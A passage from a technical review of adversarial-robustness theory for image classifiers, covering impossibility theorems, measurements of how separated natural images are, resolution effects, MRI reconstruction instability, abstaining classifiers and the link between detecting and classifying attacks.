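They estimated the limit for real datasets by training generators with *d* = 100. The table gives the size of the change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the generated images, as a percentage of a typical image's length.

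| Pictures | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary networks | Network trained to resist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 36% | 0.39% to 1.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.020% to 0.023% | 0.20% |

On CIFAR-10, even the network trained to resist attack was 50 times more fragile than the limit requires, a gap the theorem can't explain. Fawzi and colleagues think their estimate of smoothness may be too conservative, which would set the limit on robustness too high, but they expect better classifiers to come closer to it.

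A further theorem in the paper helps explain why one attack often works on several networks. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 2% of the generated pictures, and no label covers more than 48%. Then, for at least 94% of pictures, a single change of L2 size 3*L* or less changes the label that each classifier gives. Any two accurate classifiers agree on most pictures, so they must be vulnerable to many of the same changes.

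### Networks with random weights

Another group of results concerns a fixed picture and a randomly drawn network. Bastounis and colleagues explain the idea with a weighted sum. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so random weights usually give a picture a score close to zero. Changing the picture in the direction of the weights moves the score much more than a random change of the same size. For a random 224-by-224 colour picture with values centred on zero, a change of about 1/388 (0.26%) of the picture's length as a vector typically brings the score to zero.

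*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends earlier results to convolutional networks. The input has *d* channels at each position, such as red, green and blue. The usual random weights have no preferred direction, so applying the same rotation to the channel values at every position doesn't change the probability of any outcome. If the network's score changes sign whenever its input does, half of the rotated inputs have a positive score and half a negative one. Because measure concentrates in the high-dimensional space of rotations, most of these inputs must lie close to one whose score has the opposite sign. A second theorem, for ReLU networks of fixed depth, uses a weaker balance between positive and negative scores instead of an exact split.

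This symmetry argument works, but the symmetry is in the random choice of weights rather than in the images. It is also a continuous, high-dimensional family of rotations instead of 1,024 separate shifts.

The result is of little use for raw pixels. For a given input, the first theorem guarantees a successful change of at most τ/√(*d* − 2) times the input's length, with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32). For a probability of 99%, τ has to be about 13. The guarantee is stronger for inputs whose channel values vary in many directions, but a colour picture has only three channels, and the theorem requires an even number. With four channels, the limit on the change would still be more than four times the picture's length.

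A network with random weights also hasn't been trained to recognise anything, so its labels are meaningless and an attack can't make them wrong. Bastounis and colleagues call this setting "somewhat artificial". The theorems suggest that a network can be fragile before training, but not that it must stay fragile afterwards. Networks trained to resist attack are far more robust than ordinary ones, so the choice of weights matters.

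### What each theorem assumes

The four results make different assumptions:

| Result | Classifiers | Pictures | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Gifford | Any | Most of each class, all pixel arrays counted equally | L0, L2 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any | Most of a class whose density is limited | L0, L2 |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Any | Most pictures from a smooth generator | Any norm |
| *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* | Random weights | Any given input | L2 |

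Bastounis and colleagues compare twelve results. The six that hold for any classifier assume that the attacked pictures are drawn at random from some distribution. The three that hold for an arbitrary picture instead restrict the classifier to linear rules, linear approximations of networks, or networks with random weights. None of the twelve covers every classifier and every picture, and no theorem could, because a classifier that gives every picture the same label is never unstable.

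Only seven of the twelve theorems come with a method for finding the harmful change, and none of the four in the table do. However, attackers rarely have trouble finding such a change for real networks.

Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practice, but they think current theory offers "a plausible high-level explanation" for the weaknesses that experiments find. For photographs, that explanation depends on assumptions about the data, because proving claim 3 for all useful classifiers requires an assumption about where photographs lie in the cube. Researchers can test such an assumption by measuring real pictures.

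## Whether natural images escape the theorems, and what resolution does

The impossibility theorems assume that images are spread widely through the space of possible images. If natural images instead fill small regions with gaps between them, a classifier can put its boundary in the gaps. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a tiny volume, and that one does exist if the classes are far enough apart.

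### When a robust classifier can exist

Data are localised if nearly all of their probability sits in a region of exponentially small volume. Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", although this is almost the opposite of concentration of measure. Their definition requires some set with a volume of at most *Ce*^(−*n*ε) to contain all but a share δ of a class's probability, where *n* is the number of dimensions and *C* is a constant.

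They scale the pictures to fit inside a ball of radius 1. They prove that if a classifier labels all but a fraction δ of the pictures correctly, even after any L2 change of up to ε, at least one class is localised with the same ε and δ.

To see why, take the region *A* that receives a class's label. A picture of that class is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the edge of *A*. Call this inner part the core. For at least one class, the core must contain all but a share δ of the pictures. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result about volumes, limits the size of the core. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside *A*, and the inequality then implies

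$$\mathrm{Vol}(\text{core}) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A) \;\le\; e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$$

Similarly, removing the outer tenth of an orange's radius leaves 73% of its volume, but doing the same to a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than 10^−140 of its volume.

This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because Pal and colleagues also assume that no change of size ε can move a picture out of the ball of radius 1. All the pictures then lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, whose volume is at most *e*^(−*n*ε) times that of the larger ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem only lowers the constant *C*, from the volume of the whole ball to that of one label's region. Localisation alone is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists.

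Two localised classes can also lie in the same place, and then no classifier can tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on distance. Each class must have a set that contains all but a share δ of its pictures, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then misclassifies at most a share δ + γ of the pictures under any change of up to ε.

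The proof assigns each class all points within ε of its own set, except where these enlarged sets overlap. A picture in its own set and more than 2ε from the others keeps its label after a change of ε, because the triangle inequality keeps it more than ε from every other set. The nearest-class rule for white and black dots relies on the same argument. The proof doesn't use the volume of the sets, so the guarantee comes from their separation.

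The classes may even cross. In one of the paper's examples, each class fills a very thin slab of a cube with sides of length 2, and the slabs cross at a right angle. Only pictures near the crossing are at risk, a share of about 2ε, or 2% when ε = 0.01.

### A sphere that defeats the bound

Shafahi and colleagues also proved their bound for points on a sphere, where it depends on a class's maximum density. Pal and colleagues constructed a class for which this bound gives no information, because the density is infinite at a pole of the sphere. The class's points lie within 0.1 of the pole, measured along the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The density rises towards the pole just fast enough to make every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere.

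The classifier in the paper isn't very robust, though, because it puts the boundary at the edge of the polar class. A change of 0.05 can flip half of that class, and a change of 0.1 can flip all of it. Almost none of the other class flips until the change approaches a quarter of the way around the sphere, because nearly all of its points lie close to the equator.

That suggests a better boundary. In 100 dimensions, moving the boundary to 0.6 from the pole gives every point of the polar class a robust radius of at least 0.5. Only about one in a million points of the other class is then misclassified or within 0.5 of the boundary. In this example, concentration of measure leaves a wide gap in which to place the boundary.

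### How far apart photographs are

Measurement can partly settle whether photographs have such gaps. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four standard collections for the closest pair, in L∞ distance, of training pictures with different labels. The largest radius that any classifier could guarantee for all of those pictures is half that distance.

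| Pictures | Closest pair with different labels | Best guaranteed radius | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

For CIFAR-10, the best radius is 27 brightness levels, while the usual attack can change each value by at most eight. Test pictures were also well separated from training pictures of other classes, except for a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures. In SVHN, for example, Yang and colleagues had to remove three of 73,257 pictures. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, measured in L1, L2 and L∞ distance.

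So a classifier exists that labels all of these pictures correctly and resists the usual attacks on them, but the same is true of almost any finite set of pictures. For example, in a set of 50,000 randomly labelled 32-by-32 pictures of random static, every pair will almost certainly be more than 0.9 apart in L∞, over four times the smallest gap in CIFAR-10. Because the labels are random, no classifier could learn from them how to label new pictures correctly. L∞ distance is also large whenever two pictures differ strongly in even a single value.

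A gap between classes also doesn't guarantee that the nearest known picture has the right label. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other class but even farther from the known members of its own. The nearest-class rule in the proofs assumes that we know every member of a class, including photographs that haven't been taken yet.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the full distribution of photographs. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since the test sets contained none apart from a few involving bad pictures. They also found that the most robust networks did much better on training pictures than on new ones. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this gap. That fits the idea that robustness is difficult because networks generalise poorly to new pictures, rather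 than because the classes are too close together.

### The best achievable robustness

Researchers at the University of Virginia tested concentration of measure on real pictures more directly. A classifier's error region is the set of pictures it gets wrong. They define an attack as successful if a small change moves a picture into that region. For a given error rate, the most robust classifier has the error region with the fewest other pictures nearby. If real pictures behaved like points on a high-dimensional sphere, every region containing 5% of them would be close to nearly all the rest.

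Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for error regions that avoid this. Images tend to form dense clusters, so their program covered the clusters with boxes and treated everything outside them as the error region. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, used a simpler region, everything on one side of a flat boundary. They checked the method on bell-shaped data, where the correct answer is known to be 84.13%, and got 84.18%.

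The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured on images the search did not use. The last column includes the ordinary errors.

| Error region | Ordinary errors | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Outside a set of boxes (2019) | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Outside a set of boxes, larger region (2019) | 14.2% | 29.2% |
| One side of a flat cut (2021) | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| A real network trained to resist attack (2018) | 12.7% | 53.0% |

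With the flat cut, an attack adds only about one percentage point to the error rate, and doubling the attack to 16/255 raises the error rate to only 7.3%. The search may have missed regions where an attack would add even fewer errors, so apart from sampling error, the best achievable robustness is at least as high as the search found. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure isn't an important cause of networks' vulnerability on these collections. For pictures of this size and attacks of this strength, the results are good evidence against claim 3, that every classifier must be unstable on most natural images.

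The estimates don't provide a usable classifier, however. The classifier they describe gives the true label everywhere outside the error region, so building it requires already knowing the true labels.

The error regions can be unnatural too. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives an example with two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The best error region lies on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. The pictures there are the easiest to classify, and no sensible classifier would get them wrong. Zhang and Evans confirmed that real classifiers make mistakes on ambiguous pictures, using CIFAR-10H, which has labels from many people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. On a scale from 0 to 2, ambiguity averaged below 0.1 across all the pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 across those that the leading robust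 networks got wrong.

They then searched only for error regions at least that ambiguous. For a classifier with about 8% ordinary errors, the estimate of the best robust accuracy fell from 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. The 82% estimate applies only to classifiers whose mistakes resemble those of 2021 networks. It could also be too low, because a better search might find regions that allow higher robust accuracy. The earlier estimate rose from about 82% to over 93% when the search improved. Still, the lower estimate suggests that ambiguous images account for part of the shortfall that concentration of measure can't explain.

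### Class volumes at higher resolution

All of these estimates use pictures of 28 or 32 pixels a side. To test larger ones, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took three collections of large pictures and shrank each to several sizes, so that the content stayed the same while the number of values changed:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
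- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

They began with the volume that each class occupies. They drew a box around all the pictures of a class, lined up with the directions in which those pictures vary most, and converted its volume to a rate:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}$$

If λ stays the same as *n* grows, the volume shrinks exponentially. The average rate over the classes in fact went up:

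| Pictures | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The typical width of the box is *e*^(−λ), so for VegSeed it falls from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to about 0.05 at 96 by 96. The box for a typical seed class has a volume of around 10^−1,070 at the lower resolution and around 10^−35,000 at the higher. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a finer grid mainly adds directions in which the pictures hardly vary.

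These volumes are far too small for the bound by Shafahi and colleagues to be useful. For such classes, it gives a probability below zero unless the attack's mean squared error (the average of the squared changes) exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 by 32 pixels, that threshold is about 0.25, or a typical change of 129 brightness levels per value. Real attacks in the study typically needed a mean squared error between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or a change of about 0.25 to 2.5 levels.

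The volumes themselves are uncertain. A VegSeed class has only 300 photographs, which can vary in at most 299 directions, so a box around them in thousands of dimensions has zero volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. They describe these pictures as a numerical device, not as a faithful sample of the class. In most directions, the width of the box reflects the alterations rather than differences between photographs.

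At 96 by 96 pixels, the pictures have 27,648 dimensions, barely fewer than the number of pictures, so the narrowest sides of the box look narrower than they are. For independent, bell-shaped data, a standard calculation puts the effect on λ at about 0.4, much less than the rise from 0.80 to 2.91. The true effect could be larger because the pictures are altered copies of the same 300 photographs and so aren't independent. The box also doesn't measure the distance between classes, on which Pal and colleagues' guarantee depends.

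### Attacks at higher resolution

Since the theorem did not apply, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked four types of real network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large model trained on pictures with captions. They trained each type without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a program that removes noise. They repeated this at four image sizes (64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side) on three image collections, for a total of 192 networks.

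For each network, they found the smallest mean squared error needed to change the network's label for 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, this error was smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 for every type of network and every defence, by a factor of about 5 to 340. For the most robust network at each size, the error fell about sixfold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB.

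Forcing a particular wrong label took a larger perturbation than causing any wrong label, but not much larger. For the most robust VegSeed networks, the required mean squared error was 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as large at 400, averaged over the target labels. In L2 distance, those ratios are about 2 and 1.5.

These results seem to refute Turnbull and Čevora's advice to raise the resolution. But mean squared error is an average per value, and a 400-pixel picture has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one. The L2 distance is the square root of the number of values times the mean squared error. Converting the published figures gives a different picture:

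| Pictures and network | Mean squared error, 64 pixels | Mean squared error, 400 pixels | L2, 64 pixels | L2, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, CLIP | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |
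| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 0.32 |

For CLIP on VegSeed, the error per value falls tenfold while the total distance roughly doubles. On Food-30, the L2 distance rises for all 16 combinations of network and defence. On ResynthDB, it rises for every EfficientNet and CLIP network, but falls or stays level for every MobileNet and ResNet-50. The pictures' fine detail may reveal that a generator made them, and an attacker can alter that detail with small changes.

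Turnbull and Čevora's volume bound uses a fixed L2 distance, and by that measure their advice often works, although not for the reason they give. L2 is the wrong measure for an attack that nobody should notice, because a change that looks the same at 64 and 400 pixels is 6.25 times larger in L2 at 400. On VegSeed, the L2 distance of the successful attack on CLIP only doubled, so the attack became fainter. In these experiments, higher resolution made invisible changes harder to resist.

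One point in favour of the advice is that networks trained on larger pictures usually made fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures, so they could still be more accurate overall under extremely weak attacks.

The CLIP results show the effect of changing how many values the attacker controls. They can't show what happens when the network itself takes in more values, because CLIP resizes every picture to 224 by 224 and so always reads 150,528 values. At 64 pixels, the attacker controls 12,288 values, and enlarging the picture blurs any change to them, which rules out most fine patterns. At 400 pixels, the attacker controls more values than the network reads.

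Most of the changes are also too small to store in an ordinary image file, which has 256 brightness levels. In the CLIP attack at 400 pixels, the typical change is about a tenth of one level, and saving the picture would round away at least 95% of the individual changes. An attacker limited to such files would probably need a larger change.

### Why finer pictures might be easier to attack

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had linked size to vulnerability before these experiments, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They proved that for many standard designs with random starting weights, the L1 norm of the training error's response to small input changes grows with the square root of the number of input values. The L∞ change needed to do a given amount of damage therefore shrinks at the same rate. In their experiments, the effect persisted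 after training, including training to resist attack.

By their result, if the response is spread evenly over the values, the L2 distance needed for an attack doesn't depend on resolution, so the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of values. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side would therefore reduce the error by a factor of 39. On Food-30, the measured factors were between 5 and 28, so those networks lost less robustness per value than predicted. Some ResynthDB networks lost far more.

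The number of training pictures may matter too. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a review of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, reports that learning a robust classifier takes more examples than learning an accurate one, and more still when each example has more values. The experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same 300 photographs per VegSeed class at every image size, so more photographs might reduce the effect of resolution. The experiments do not establish whether the effect comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

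### Stable networks that training doesn't find

Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers exist for well-separated classes, but not that anyone can find them. For some tasks, finding one may be impossible in practice even though it exists. For example, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) that, on specially built data, every accurate network of one size is open to attack but a larger one is stable, however well the training works.

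The right network size depends on the data, so any size chosen in advance may turn out to be wrong. They also proved that, although a suitable network exists, no algorithm, randomized or not, can reliably compute one.

Nobody has shown that photographs resemble the tasks in these proofs. Designers can also try a larger network when a smaller one fails, which the theorem about networks of fixed size doesn't rule out.

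## Whether changing the output removes the problem

Discrete labels force a boundary, so one possible remedy is to stop requiring a single label. The classifier could instead return a score, refuse to answer in doubtful cases, or return several labels at once. Turnbull and Čevora suggest outputting probability distributions. Refusing offers the clearest protection because it can stop an attacker from turning one label into another, though the attacker can still provoke refusals.

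### Scores instead of labels

The boundary proof doesn't apply to a score, which can pass through every value between 0 and 1. Turnbull and Čevora define a "soft" classifier as stable if its score is continuous, but continuity is a weak requirement. It means that a small enough change to the picture has a small effect, without saying how small is small enough. Consider this score for a number *x* between 0 and 1:

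$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1000(x-0.5)}}$$

A score can be a smooth function of *x* and still rise from 12% to 88% when *x* increases by a single brightness level around 0.5. Turnbull and Čevora concede that a continuous function can look discontinuous at a limited resolution.

A Lipschitz bound is more useful. It limits the change in the score to at most *L* times the distance moved:

$$|s(x)-s(x')| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

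For the steep score above, *L* is 250. The lowest possible *L* depends on the distance between the classes. If the closest pictures of classes *A* and *B* are a distance *D* apart, any score that is 1 on all of *A* and 0 on all of *B* has an *L* of at least 1/*D*. One score that reaches this minimum is a picture's distance to *B* divided by the sum of its distances to *A* and *B*.

The closest differently labeled training pictures that Yang and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 were 0.212 apart in L∞. A score for "cat" could therefore have an *L* of 4.7 and still be exactly right on every training picture. An attack of eight brightness levels could then lower a cat's score from 100% to no less than 85%. But like the nearest-class rule, this score requires knowing all the members of each class.

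The boundary returns when the score is used to choose between discrete actions. If a car stops whenever the score for "pedestrian" passes 50%, it has two possible responses, and the connectedness proof applies to those. The Lipschitz bound still limits which pictures are vulnerable. With an *L* of 4.7, the same attack can change the car's response only for pictures that score between about 35% and 65%. A car that brakes harder as the score rises has no sudden switch, but many decisions have no intermediate options.

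A classifier could also draw its label at random, using its scores as the probabilities. Turnbull and Čevora exclude this by assuming that the same picture always gets the same label. With random labels, the chance of each answer changes gradually as the picture changes, so there is no boundary. The attack on the cat picture would raise the chance of a wrong label from zero to at most 15%. But an attacker who can submit the picture ten times would have up to an 80% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

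### Unstable networks without labels

If discrete labels were the whole explanation, networks with continuous outputs should be stable. Reconstructing an MRI scan is a good test because it involves no labels. The scanner measures the strengths of wave patterns that together make up the picture. To save time, it usually takes fewer measurements than the picture has pixels, and a program then reconstructs the picture from them.

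*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2020) tested six networks that reconstruct MRI or CT scans. For several of them, the researchers searched for a small change to the original picture or the measurements that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. Barely visible changes produced false structures in the output of two MRI networks, and some of these would be hard for a doctor to recognise as errors. A third MRI network gradually lost a small heart shape that the researchers had drawn on a brain scan. Adding random noise to one of the harmful changes didn't remove the false structure, so the change did not have to be exact to cause the error.

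Antun and colleagues find it paradoxical that neural networks are unstable in MRI reconstruction as well as in classification. A yes-or-no question such as "is there a cat in the picture?" necessarily has a discontinuous answer, but accurate MRI reconstruction methods exist whose output depends continuously on the measurements.

Later attacks are more precise. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make two standard networks add a short white line to the middle of a scan while leaving the rest alone. They compared the size of the change before and after reconstruction, as a fraction of the picture's overall strength:

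| Network and scans | Change in the input | Change in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| UNet, knee, one receiver coil | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| UNet, knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| UNet, brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.10 |

On average, the networks magnified the change by a factor of roughly 10 to 76, though the factor varied widely, especially for UNet on brain scans. Standard measures of image quality couldn't reliably separate the altered reconstructions from good ones. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) describes similar worst-case noise for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step.

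*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason for instability that does not depend on labels. Some differences between pictures barely show up in the measurements. Suppose a scan with a tumour and one without differ by 1, but their measurements differ by only 0.01. If a network reconstructs each scan to within 0.1, its two outputs are at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 apart. A change of 0.01 in the input therefore moves the output by at least 0.8, so the network's *L* is at least 80. The more accurately a network recovers details that the scanner hardly registers, the steeper it has to be. The paper concludes that this happens whatever the design of the network.

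Not everyone agrees that instability is typical of these networks. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, point out that Antun and colleagues designed attacks for the networks but not for the conventional methods. Genzel and his co-authors trained more than 25 networks and attacked both the networks and total-variation minimisation, a conventional method with proven stability. In every setting they found networks that were at least as robust as the conventional method. Adding random noise to the training measurements was important, since networks trained on noiseless data could become unstable. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* also cites work in which conventional methods were sensitive to small changes and the networks were less so. Buğday and colleagues think the field has not reached a consensus.

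The discrete decision boundary of classifiers can't fully explain their weakness, though Genzel and colleagues attribute it to that boundary, which reconstruction networks don't have. Several of the MRI networks are fragile without one, so discrete labels aren't necessary for harmful instability. They also aren't sufficient for it on the pictures that actually occur, since Tanay and Griffin's classifier of black and white half-pictures has a discrete boundary and is very stable. Discrete labels do guarantee a jump in the output somewhere, whereas a reconstruction network can in principle avoid jumps altogether.

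### Refusing to answer

A classifier that may abstain has one more possible output, "no answer". In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) use this output to define a kind of stability that can hold everywhere. A classifier is globally robust at a distance ε if, for any two pictures within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

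The earlier example with numbers between 0 and 1 shows how this works. The correct label is "high" from 0.5 upwards and "low" below that. Suppose the classifier refuses to answer from 0.45 to 0.55. Getting from the "low" region to the "high" region now takes a change of more than 0.1, so the classifier is globally robust at 0.1. If the inputs are spread evenly, an attacker who can change them by up to 0.1 has these options:

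| Answer before the attack | What the attacker can do | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Force a refusal | 20% |
| Correct label | Force the wrong label | 0% |
| Refusal | Obtain the wrong label | 10% |

In the last row, the classifier refuses 0.46, but raising it by 0.1 gives 0.56, which gets the label "high" although the original was low. Global robustness protects only the inputs that received a label. The refused inputs are also protected only if the attack is no larger than half the width of the band, which is 0.05 here.

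Letting the classifier return "no answer" adds one more label to a finite list, so the connectedness proof still applies. There is now a boundary between "low" and "no answer", and another between "no answer" and "high". If the classifier refuses more than half of all possible pictures, the theorem by Dai and Gifford implies that most labelled pictures are close to one it refuses. The same is true for a person who leaves static unlabelled. The theorem doesn't imply that any labelled picture is close to one with a different real label.

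The harm from a refusal depends on what happens next. If a person checks the picture, the attack wastes that person's time, but in a car there may be no time to check. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker who tampers with 1% of the training data can cut the share of guaranteed answers by up to 95 percentage points, leaving the fallback to handle most inputs.

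For a real network, nobody can draw the band by hand. Leino and colleagues instead compute it from the scores. Suppose label *j* has the highest score, and *K*ᵢ is a Lipschitz bound on the score *y*ᵢ of label *i*. Within a distance ε, the leader can fall by at most *K*ⱼε and a rival can rise by at most *K*ᵢε. They give "no answer" a score of its own:

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\,\{\,y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\varepsilon\,\}$$

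If the top class still beats this score, no other class can overtake it within ε of the picture. Any two pictures that get different real labels must therefore be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the picture halfway between them would be within ε of both, and the underlying network would have to give it both labels.

The method is only useful if the bounds are small. Leino and colleagues calculate the bound by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the product is around ten million, and the classifier gives no answer for almost every input. They therefore train the network with "no answer" as an extra label that is never correct, which penalises scores that change steeply with the input. This lowers the bound to 15.8.

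| Pictures and L2 limit | Network | Correct, no refusals allowed | Correct under attack | Correct and guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0% | 45.4% | 0% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Globally robust | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 31.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.14 | Globally robust | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | Ordinary | 35.9% | 19.4% | 0% |
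| Tiny ImageNet, 0.14 | Globally robust | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.7% to 77.0% because of the different training, and then to 58.4% because the classifier refuses some pictures it would have labelled correctly. The guarantee also covers only very small changes. An L2 change of 0.14 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture alters each value by about two thirds of a brightness level. The usual L∞ attack of eight levels can have an L2 size of 1.74, about 12 times as large.

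Some of this loss comes from the method rather than from abstention itself. On CIFAR-10, the network still labelled 69.2% of pictures correctly under attack, so it may well be stable on about a tenth of all pictures where the bound is too loose to prove it. Leino and colleagues also proved that if separate bounds for each picture can guarantee a network's stability on a finite set of pictures, then a classifier exists whose stability on the same set can be guaranteed with a single global bound, though they note that training may not find it.

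### Why detecting attacks is hardly easier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a method that reliably detects altered pictures can be turned into one that labels them correctly for alterations up to half as large, given unlimited computing time. Many researchers have hoped that detecting an altered picture would be easier than labelling it correctly, and this result limits how much easier it can be.

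Suppose a detector labels a picture *x* correctly, and for every change of up to ε it either gives the same label or refuses to give one. It can serve as a classifier that always gives a label and resists changes of up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an altered picture, the classifier copies its label. If the detector refuses, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for one the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search always succeeds because *x* itself is within range. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label must be correct.

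Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it. This lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the detector rejects all those for which the classifier isn't robust.

The numerical example fits this exactly. The classifier with the refusal band gives 90% of inputs a correct label that no change of up to 0.1 can turn into the wrong one. A classifier with a threshold at 0.5 and no refusals also protects 90% of inputs, but only against changes half as large, up to 0.05.

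Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed performance would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector supposedly handled L2 changes of 2.9 on 75% of CIFAR-10 pictures. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached about 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that didn't try to fool the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Methods with proven guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. One guaranteed 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of 4/255 without refusals, and another guaranteed 37% against changes of 8/255 with refusals.

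Searching all nearby pictures is impractically slow for a real network, so a fast detector could exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Tramèr doubts that this possibility matters much for photographs, because robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than of computing power. Networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 pictures they train on, but they score lower on new ones.

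Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, take computing power into account and let the attacker submit any input, however different from a natural one. They prove that for every classification task that a program can learn efficiently enough, there is either a single attack that fools every defender that has only about the square root of the attacker's computing power, or a defence that withstands every attacker that has only about the square root of the defender's. The defence may succeed by labelling inputs correctly or by flagging attacks at a different rate from natural inputs.

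Their proof depends on each input having only one correct label. The defence flags an input when two classifiers disagree about it. Hard labels help the defender here, because if two labels differ, at least one must be wrong. When a question has many good answers, as in writing text, disagreement doesn't show that either answer is wrong. For such tasks, Gluch and colleagues constructed an example where neither the attack nor the defence exists when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) similarly treats detecting and correcting errors as equivalent in classification, where there are few possible outputs, but not in general.

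### Several labels and finer labels

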